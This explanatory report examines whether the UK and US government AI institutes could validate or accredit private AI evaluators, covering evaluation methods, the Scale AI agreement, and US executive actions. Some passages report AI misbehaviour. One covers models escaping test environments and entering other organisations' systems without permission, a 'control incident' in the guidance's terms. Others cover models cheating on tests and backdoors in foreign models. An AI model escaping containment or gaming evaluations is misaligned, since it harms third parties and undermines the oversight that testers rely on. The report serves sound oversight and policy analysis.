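# Validating private AI evaluators: the role of the UK and US government AI institutes

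## What would it mean for a government institute to validate a private AI evaluator?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do when a determined user pushes it. For example, an evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a practice computer network, or how much help it gives a novice with dangerous chemistry. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, evaluate their own products, and governments also run some evaluations. Private evaluators are companies and non-profits outside both government and the developer. Companies, lawmakers and governments increasingly rely on private evaluators' findings.

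Nobody has the settled job of deciding which private AI evaluators are competent, or whether their tests work. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues write that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute whose staff test advanced models and publish advice on how to do it, which makes the two institutes obvious candidates for the job. Whether they could do it depends a good deal on what "validating an evaluator" means, because people use such phrases for several quite different acts.

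### Who the private evaluators are

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers give a model long technical tasks, mostly in software, and see how far it gets without human help. A model that can work unaided for hours is more useful but also harder to control.

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, builds tests for businesses and governments. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale ran roughly 30 leading models through the set. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had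 themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

Other firms examine a company's procedures instead of its models. In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation runs its AI work. This kind of auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks records, but does not have to test any models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more demanding audits, in which auditors would have deep access to a developer's confidential information and would examine its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper argues that testing a model in isolation is not enough, partly because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Little of this exists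 yet, and the paper places the best current practice at the lowest of its four levels of assurance.

These differences matter to anyone validating private evaluators. An institute staffed mainly by machine-learning researchers is probably better equipped to judge METR's tasks or Scale's questions than to judge Schellman's interviews.

### The two institutes

The UK institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote before the name change, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. The paper presents the institute as one third-party evaluator among others. Such evaluators, public or private, can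 verify companies' claims and find weaknesses that the developer missed, and state bodies can add expertise in national security. None of this gives the institute authority over other evaluators. The paper also describes the science as "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

The US government announced its institute in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In an opinion piece the next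 day, Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The latest renaming, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is harder to date. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still used the old name on 21 July 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). NIST last edited its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. By 28 October FedScoop was describing the center as "recently renamed". The change therefore came between 21 July and 28 October 2026, very probably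 in the four weeks after the order, though the link between the order and the new name is an inference.

The institute's stated business with evaluators did not change with the name. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute undertakes to "establish voluntary agreements with private sector SI developers and evaluators", where SI is simply the government's new abbreviation for AI. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported the same undertaking in its summary of the 2025 mandate. The rest of the current list covers several other jobs:

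- guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems
- tests of American and foreign models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- work with other federal agencies on evaluation methods
- resistance to foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome

Nowhere does NIST list a power to accredit, certify or license anyone.

DualChem came out of a voluntary joint research agreement that Scale and the institute announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Such an agreement is an arrangement to work together, not a finding that Scale is good at testing, although a reader who sees both names on a benchmark could easily mistake it for one.

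### Four acts that people confuse

| Act | What it concerns | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Method validation | A test | Evidence shows that the test measures what it is meant to measure, with known error |
| Accreditation | An organisation | The organisation is competent and impartial enough to carry out a stated kind of test |
| Certification | A product, system or process | It meets stated requirements |
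| Licensing | A trade | The holder has legal permission to do a job that others may not do |

Larkfield, an invented firm, tests whether AI models help with cyberattacks. It gives a model software tools and 100 "capture the flag" challenges. In each challenge, the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. The UK institute uses this format extensively, and one advantage is that a computer can do the scoring. A new model solves 12 of the 100 challenges, and Larkfield reports that the model would give little help to an unskilled attacker.

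Validating the method means testing whether the score supports that conclusion. A researcher might give one group of novices an AI model and another group only a search engine, then set both groups a realistic attack on a sealed network. Repeating this with several models would show whether a higher flag count goes with a bigger advantage for the people using the model. The researcher would also rerun the challenges to learn how much the count varies by chance. The count also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. More elicitation might raise the count from 12 flags to 40.

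Staff at the AI Security Institute give several reasons to expect this stage to be difficult. They say that automated tests do not mirror real use and that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, and they advise against drawing strong claims from such tests alone. If the validation still succeeds, a reader can conclude that the challenges, when run as described, measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks to within a stated margin, but cannot tell whether Larkfield ran them that way.

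Accreditation deals with that gap. An assessor visits Larkfield and checks its staff training, its records, its precautions against leaks of the challenges, and who pays it. The assessor may also set a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same item and compare their results with a reference value. A reader can then expect Larkfield to do this kind of work properly and impartially. But a firm can carry out a bad test correctly, so accreditors in older fields ask laboratories for evidence that their methods work. Accreditation therefore depends on method validation. Where no validated method exists, the assessor can do little more than confirm that the firm follows its own procedures.

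Certification would concern the model. Suppose a standard allowed a maximum of 20 flags, and a certifier relied on Larkfield's result to confirm that the model met it. A reader could conclude that this version of the model stayed within the limit when tested in this way, but not that the model is safe. Even the narrower conclusion may not hold for long, since the developer may update the model or connect it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

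If the law required a licence for this work, what Larkfield's licence told a reader would depend on its conditions. If the licensing authority required accreditation and validated methods, the licence would carry the assurance of both. If it required only a fee and proof of insurance, the licence would show only that Larkfield had paid and was insured. A licence mainly adds the threat that the authority will withdraw it and put the firm out of that line of work. Several US bills and laws provide for government approval of private bodies that audit or verify AI systems, often under the name "independent verification organisations".

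People who ask for AI evaluators to be validated mostly seem to want both method validation, which checks that a test is sound, and accreditation, which checks that the evaluator is competent to run it. Neither is a judgment about any particular model.

### Where a state institute could stand

In established fields these acts fit into a chain:

standard → accreditor → evaluator → developer → public

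A standards body defines good work in a written standard. An accreditor checks evaluators against that standard, the evaluator examines the developer's product or procedures, and the developer shows the result to customers, insurers and regulators. Schellman's audit of Anthropic included all of these steps. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a private American body, accredits Schellman.

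Most of the upper part of the chain is missing for tests of dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An institute could intervene at four points.

A government institute could write the evaluation method, and both the UK and US institutes already do some of this. On 24 November 2026 the US institute asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July an international network of ten members, including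 the UK and the US, completed its first guidance document on best practice. An institute needs no legal power to write guidance, but no evaluator has to follow it. There is also a limit to how much of a test an institute can publish. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which is why Scale holds back DualChem's data. A public method may therefore need questions that someone keeps secret.

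The institute could act as an accreditor and check the evaluator. Neither institute's published mission includes this, although NIST, the US institute's parent agency, runs an accreditation programme for laboratories in other fields. Brundage and colleagues instead want the evaluation community to set up an accreditation programme, and policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Government would have the final say over that body's standards, and so would oversee evaluators indirectly.

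An institute with access to the same model could repeat Larkfield's challenges and compare the counts. This is the most direct check on a single result, but it is slow, so an institute could probably do it only for a sample of private tests. In the scheme that staff at the AI Security Institute set out, even a light automated round takes one to two weeks from start to report, and a round with full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. Matching counts would not prove the result correct, because Larkfield and the institute could both get the same wrong count of 12 flags by putting too little effort into elicitation.

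Finally, an institute could approve a firm or a model in the government's name. The public would probably give this more weight than anything else an institute could do. But the institutes currently have the least basis for this step, because a licence requires a law that authorises it, and a certificate of safety requires mature science, which the UK institute's staff thought was lacking.

Private firms may instead see themselves as suppliers to the institutes. Fenkell told FedScoop that government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could keep building tests in any field that officials care about. An institute that had developed a benchmark with Scale would be in an awkward position if it later had to judge Scale's work.

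## What has the UK AI Security Institute done about private evaluators?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) appears never to have accredited or formally approved a private evaluator. Its public index of posts, which goes back to February 2024, listed no scheme for approving evaluators as of 25 November 2026. A secret scheme is unlikely, because evaluators would need to know about it to apply, and an approval would be of little use if customers couldn't see it.

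Validating private evaluators also lies outside the institute's remit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the institute focuses on the security risks of advanced AI and on evaluations that developers conduct, not on the wider market for AI testing and auditing. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute should help private firms become trusted providers, but accepts that this would go beyond its role as a security research body and would need a political decision.

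The institute does, however, influence how private evaluators work, mostly by giving things away.

### Inspect

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software that runs many of its own evaluations. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform* lists datasets, solvers and scorers as the three parts of an Inspect evaluation. The dataset holds the prompts and the target answers. The solver puts each prompt to the model, and can give it tools or let it work through many steps. The scorer compares the model's output with the targets and adds up the results. If Larkfield, the invented firm from the previous section, used Inspect, its 100 hacking challenges would be the dataset, and the scorer would check whether the model had found each piece of hidden text. Inspect also keeps a detailed log of every run, so someone else can see what the model did.

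Several well-known evaluators rely on Inspect. According to AISI, Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. Apollo said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", and it now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Other government institutes have also adopted Inspect. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the supporting infrastructure that serious testing needs, such as safe places to run untrusted code and ways to audit researchers' calls to developers' models.

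None of this checks whether an evaluator is competent. The institute published Inspect under the permissive open-source MIT licence, so anyone can download it without applying. Using it is therefore little evidence of a firm's competence. Larkfield could run its challenges in Inspect and still give the model too few attempts at each one, although the logs would make that mistake easier for an outside assessor to find. Because evaluators share the tool, a bug in it could also mislead all of them in the same way.

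### Rules for evaluations that outsiders submit

The institute comes closest to a formal check when it accepts tests written by others. Before the institute changed its name in 2025, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, set out the conditions for adding a test to the institute's collection on autonomous systems, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves.

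Submitters must build their test in Inspect, follow a code template and make the scoring fully automatic. They must include a "canary string", a unique run of characters that helps the institute detect whether the test has leaked into a model's training data. They must also supply a log in which a human or a leading model completes at least one sample of the test, or one sample per category if the test has several categories. They must run the test on a leading model and check the logs for faults, such as broken tools, that would lower the score. If a reviewer from the institute approves the submission, the institute moves the test into a private collection and takes over its maintenance.

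Black and colleagues also recommend several practices that they do not require. Authors should ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier. A test should measure one capability and stay difficult for the next 12 to 24 months. Authors should avoid having a model give numerical marks, which has known problems of accuracy and bias.

This is a real check of the test, but not of the firm that wrote it. The institute maintains the approved test in its own collection, so the review reveals little about how well the firm would run it for a paying client. The review also does little to validate the method. One completed sample shows that the task is possible and that the scoring works, but not how much the score varies by chance or whether a high score is associated with danger outside the test. Black and colleagues describe tests submitted to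 the institute, not tests it commissions, so the terms of its paid contracts may differ.

### Grants, joint work and guidance

The institute also pays outsiders. In November 2024 it launched a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. It funded Epoch AI, a research group, to ask AI researchers how far AI might automate their work and how to test for the abilities involved. It has also funded safety research in general. For example, it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on systemic AI safety and named 20 recipients in April 2025.

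The institute sometimes works with private evaluators. In early 2026 it published research with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, on how much text a model should be allowed to read and write during a hacking test. They found that evaluators need to set this limit high to understand what recent models can do. Any firm that sets a low limit to save money on computing will probably report that a model is less capable than it is.

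The institute has to form some view of an organisation before awarding it a grant or choosing it as a partner. But that view concerns one project, and the institute does not publish it as a rating. A grant is therefore not a finding of competence, and neither is the US institute's agreement with Scale.

The institute publishes non-binding guidance that anyone can read. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several of its practices that a private evaluator could copy. Staff write down their methods, and even draft the report, before they get access to the model, so that they improvise less if testing is rushed. They use one set of tasks to find the best way of prompting a model and a different set to measure it, because a score on practised tasks would be too high. The paper also lists what an evaluator needs from the developer, including a version of the model without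 its safety training and a promise not to log the tests. Staff present these lessons as the start of a conversation rather than as firm recommendations.

Later publications are more specific. They include principles for evaluating safeguards (February 2025), a protocol for elicitation experiments (July 2025) and two free tools (second half of 2026). One tool helps evaluators follow an agent's work through its transcript, and the other stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Evaluators can ignore all of this without penalty, and nobody at the institute is responsible for checking whether those who claim to follow the advice actually do.

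### The government's separate route

Officials elsewhere in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, have taken up the question of which private evaluators are competent. Their roadmap of 3 September 2025 covers "AI assurance", meaning any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including bias audits, risk assessments and performance tests. The UK government counted 524 companies in this market, which employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Tests of advanced models for dangerous capabilities are probably a small part of this market.

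The government admitted that the quality of these services was unclear. Some certificates of competence existed, but customers could not easily tell how good they were, and none came from a certifier accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Officials considered three remedies.

| Option | What it would cover | Attraction | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual auditors and testers | Firms could show that their staff are qualified | It depends on training and qualifications that are still missing |
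| Process certification | A way of working, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Services would be more consistent from firm to firm | It is slow and costly, and best practice is unsettled |
| Accreditation | A firm | Customers would get a mark of credibility | Standards are few, and firms' services vary too much |

Officials chose professional certification and judged that the market was not mature enough for the other two options, including process certification, which is the closest to method validation. As a reason to put off process certification, they pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost keeps many firms away. They also worried that certificates would suggest a "consensus where it does not exist", and that firms would find it harder to update a certified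 method. Both worries seem well founded for capability tests. Black and colleagues ask for tests that stay difficult for 12 to 24 months, so a year-long approval could take up half or all of a test's useful life.

However, certifying people does not entirely avoid the problem. Examiners still need to know what good practice in capability testing is, and a qualified tester can still use a bad test. The government partly conceded the first point when it judged that setting up a regulated professional body immediately would be premature. It planned a consortium that would first develop a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills the job requires, and a list of the information assurance firms need from their clients. A certification scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with AI auditors, because auditing is relatively mature.

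The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and those three tasks make up its first year of work, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association techUK. A certification scheme is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and the department has made more progress on this. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice of 12 February, describes a new centre that will help to create testing tools and study good practice in evaluation, with a focus on highly capable systems. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute and the nearest equivalent to NIST, runs it. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists the contract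 at £10.5 million before tax for four years to March 2030, and records that the department chose NPL without a competition. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If so, it may take nearly all of the money, although the figures may not be directly comparable because the contract is worth £12.6 million with tax.

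This centre may matter more to private evaluators than the professional scheme. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, said that the laboratory would lead in "developing and validating scientifically robust technical AI assurance capabilities". NPL's launch invitation, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, mentions repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI, and methods for defining what a test measures. This is method validation, or at least the groundwork for it. The UK institute will have a part in the measurement work, since techUK names the institute and NPL as its joint anchors, but NPL has the contract and the money.

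### What UKAS approves

UKAS accredits organisations that certify, test or inspect things. Its main AI project concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI that Schellman used when it audited Anthropic. UKAS accredits the bodies that issue certificates for this standard but does not issue them itself. In September 2025 it reported that seven certification bodies, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to accreditation, and that 12 more had applications under way. It was carrying out assessments in the UK, the US, China and India.

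The resulting chain looks like this:

UKAS → certification body → a company's management of its AI work

UKAS checks that a body such as BSI is good at auditing management systems, and BSI audits the company's management system. The process includes no capability test, and neither UKAS nor BSI needs to run a model.

Larkfield might well earn such a certificate even if it reported that a model captured 12 flags when the same model would have captured 40 with more elicitation. A management standard does not specify how hard a tester must try to draw out a model's abilities, or how large an error is acceptable. The certificate would still be useful, because a well-managed firm is probably less likely to leak its challenges or overlook a conflict of interest. The government thought that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to raise the quality of assurance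 firms in the near term. Officials expected general requirements for a firm's practices and skills to be hard to write, because the market was so new and the firms' services were so varied.

UKAS could in principle accredit firms for the testing itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute help to set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS then approve the firms that meet them, which would give government buyers a list of suppliers. This seems a sensible division of labour, because UKAS knows how to assess an organisation but has had to hire AI specialists under contract, while the institute has the specialists but no experience of accreditation. The hard part would be specifying what counts as a competent capability test. The government postponed process certification because there were no settled answers to that question.

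### The institute's legal position

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and would need legislation to get that power. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, adds that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers.

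According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. An institute that checked private evaluators by repeating their tests could not have done so with new models during that time.

Ministers discussed new AI laws in 2026, but none of the headline measures would give the institute authority over private evaluators. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mentions possible changes to the Cyber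 Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. These changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and the protection of services such as hospitals from AI systems that escape human control. The government also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed and tested. Private evaluators might benefit from that support, but the government has yet to give details.

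The government's position may still change. On 30 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published a letter to the Prime Minister, and Burnham wrote to Parliament's Liaison Committee about AI the same day. A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that most of these models come from the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to them if it regulated alone. Without such a law, no developer in Britain has to hire an evaluator, approved or not. Any British approval scheme would therefore be voluntary for now, and evaluators would have a reason to join only if customers, insurers or foreign governments asked to see the result.

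## What has the US institute done about private evaluators?

In February 2025 the US institute went further than the UK institute by choosing Scale AI, a private company that later built the DualChem benchmark, to test AI models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale as the first outside evaluator "authorized" to do this work. This appears to be the closest either institute has come to approving a private evaluator.

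The institute had no power to license anyone, so Scale's "authorized" status was not a licence. Any firm could test AI models without the institute's permission, and still can. Scale gained a government partner and a share in tests that the government would help to write.

### The agreement with Scale AI

The institute and Scale AI planned to develop the tests together, with Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, working on the company's behalf. Scale would then run the tests for developers of any size that asked. In its announcement, Scale said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and compared them to tests of whether a student is ready for college.

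A developer would take the tests once and could then share the results with the US institute and the other government institutes in the international network, or keep them private. Scale AI expected the US institute to use evaluation data to inform standards and policy, but what the institute learned would probably have been skewed, because a developer with an embarrassing result would have had little reason to share it.

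The argument for the arrangement was mostly about capacity. Until then, according to FedScoop, the institute's voluntary testing had involved only large AI companies. Scale AI argued that without outside testers, governments would have to build expensive testing infrastructure of their own and would still be unlikely to meet demand. That seems right. Staff at the UK institute have found that a round of expert testing can take several weeks, so a government team will have to leave most models to someone else.

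Neither Scale AI nor FedScoop gave criteria for the institute's choice or mentioned a competition, an inspection or a trial test. Scale AI instead cited its researchers' work measuring models' dual-use knowledge in biosecurity and cybersecurity, developing a way to stress-test AI systems that browse the web, and helping to create Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of reasoning. The Department of Defense had also given the company a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test large language models.

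This record is decent evidence that Scale can write tests. It is weaker evidence of how carefully Scale would run them for a paying client, or how it would handle a conflict of interest. FedScoop noted that Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI, so some of the developers whose models it tested might also be its customers.

An accreditor would have published its requirements, assessed any firm that applied, and stated which tests the approval covered and when it expired. If Larkfield, the invented firm, had wanted the same status as Scale in February 2025, it would have had no published standard to meet and no application to fill in.

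Scale published DualChem, a benchmark from the partnership, 20 months later, which is good evidence that the joint research continued. The benchmark does not show how many developers used the testing service that Scale advertised in 2025, or whether any of them sent their results to the institute.

### Agreements with developers

The institute also has agreements with developers. News reports often describe these in similar terms, but the institute does the testing under them, and no private evaluator has to be involved.

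| | Agreement with Scale AI | Agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | August 2024 (OpenAI, Anthropic) and May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) |
| Who runs the tests | Scale | The institute, with help from other agencies |
| Whose models | Any developer that asks | The developer that signed |
| Who sees the results | Scale, the developer, and any institute the developer chooses | The government and the developer |

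OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the institute, and gave it access to new models before and after release. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, summarises the terms. Developers may hand over a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, a tester who asks about nerve agents mostly learns how often the model refuses, not what information it could provide. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government can also run tests in classified settings, which may be necessary when a realistic question about weapons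 would itself be secret. The developer then receives the findings and decides whether to change anything.

By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not yet released. Digital Policy Alert doesn't break these down by subject, but judging by the institute's mandate, a good share probably covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute also tests foreign models for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The institute needed no agreement to test this model, because anyone could download its weights.

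Running more than 40 evaluations has given the institute a lot of practice and a stock of results that it could in principle compare with a private evaluator's results on the same models. If Larkfield found 12 flags where government testers had found 40, someone should investigate the difference.

But Larkfield would be unlikely to find out, because it probably wouldn't see the institute's reference result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The institute could compare the results privately and tell the evaluator, but developers might object to that use of confidential findings, and Digital Policy Alert mentions no such plan in the 2026 agreements.

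### Guidance for evaluators

Most private evaluators will never sign an agreement with the US institute. They are more likely to encounter its publications, all of which are voluntary to follow.

NIST is taking comments on the institute's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift (NIST Special Publication 2400-801) until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies, such as the experiment with novice hackers that could validate Larkfield's challenges, are expensive, and two firms that recruit different people or give them different amounts of time could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common method would therefore be useful even if it were imperfect. However, this is the first public draft, so a firm that designs a study around it now may find that the final version differs.

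The institute has also written on its research blog about models that cheat on tests. A model cheats when it gets the right answer in a way the test's author did not intend, such as finding a published solution online. If Larkfield's model had looked up five of its 12 flags, the score would overstate its hacking skill. NIST lists independent evaluators, developers and users among the people who use such tests.

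Two other projects concern benchmarks more generally. The first is the international network's guidance of July 2026, which the US institute shares with the other members and which is not an American standard. The second is the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform NIST launched the same month. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will provide "exclusive data" to grade how well models perform in certain areas. If "exclusive" means that developers cannot see the questions beforehand, the platform would avoid testing models on questions they have trained on. However, nobody has announced a version that grades evaluators rather than models.

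The guidance that applies most directly to a private evaluator's own conduct is about accidents and came out in October 2026. The institute wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps to protect American networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. METR's work fits that description closely.

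The agencies had recent testing incidents to consider. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents.

The same thing could happen at Larkfield. A capable model might find a way out of the practice network and start searching a real company's server. NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event a control incident: an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the operator's rules or security measures. They set out ten practices in five stages:

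- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
- **Respond:** keep and analyse the evidence, and shut the activity down.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen the containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

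Following the ten practices would help show whether Larkfield can be trusted to run a dangerous test responsibly, which is part of what an accreditor would want to know, but it would not make the firm's count of flags more accurate. An assessor could turn several of the practices into questions with clear answers, such as whether the firm keeps its logs and who can stop a test in the middle of the night.

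For now, though, a firm that follows the institute's guidance can only speak for itself.

| What Larkfield might tell a client | Would it be true? |
|---|---|
| "We used NIST's draft on uplift to design this study." | Yes, if it did so, but the client has only Larkfield's word for it |
| "Our study complies with the NIST standard on uplift." | No, because the document is a draft of voluntary practices |
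| "NIST has approved our methods." | No, because publishing guidance involves no review of the firms that use it |

The first claim is still useful, because a client who knows which document Larkfield followed can ask for the study's design and compare it with that document. A client could also write the guidance into a contract, so that Larkfield would have to follow it or risk not being paid. Insurers could do the same with the practices on incidents. The institute would not help enforce either arrangement.

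### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate federal process for examining advanced models. The order directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. A model that showed enough ability would count as a "covered frontier model", a term officials had 60 days to define.

Developers can then volunteer for a review. The government gets up to 30 days to examine a new model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come some time later. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing or compulsory clearance.

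NIST has a small part in this work. For the benchmarks and early-access arrangements, the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first, followed by the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and the Department of Defense, but not NIST. It does list NIST among the agencies that were to work with the Treasury on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. So the White House gave the lead on an important set of official AI tests to an intelligence agency, not to NIST. The institute's staff may well contribute in practice, since they have more experience of testing unreleased models than most of the government.

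Keeping a hacking benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on it, by accident or otherwise, and criminals from reading it for ideas. But secrecy also makes the benchmark much less useful to private evaluators. Larkfield could test whether its own challenges rank models in the same order as the government's only if its staff had security clearances and an invitation. Outside scientists could not check whether the benchmark measures what officials think it does.

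The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money and left unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work, including developing the benchmarks. Private evaluators might do some of that work as contractors, though the Congressional Research Service does not mention them in that role.

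The government has kept the framework for the reviews secret as well. A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline and planned to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

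The government had not released the framework by 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to the President (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked it to release the standards, requirements and structure of the process. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own laws.

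Private evaluators could make a similar complaint. With a public framework, they would know which abilities the government worries about and how much evidence it considers enough. They could then design their tests to match, and a developer could hire one of them to find problems before the official review began.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 gives private evaluators a much more prominent place. President Trump signed the two-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Mascellino, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

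1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

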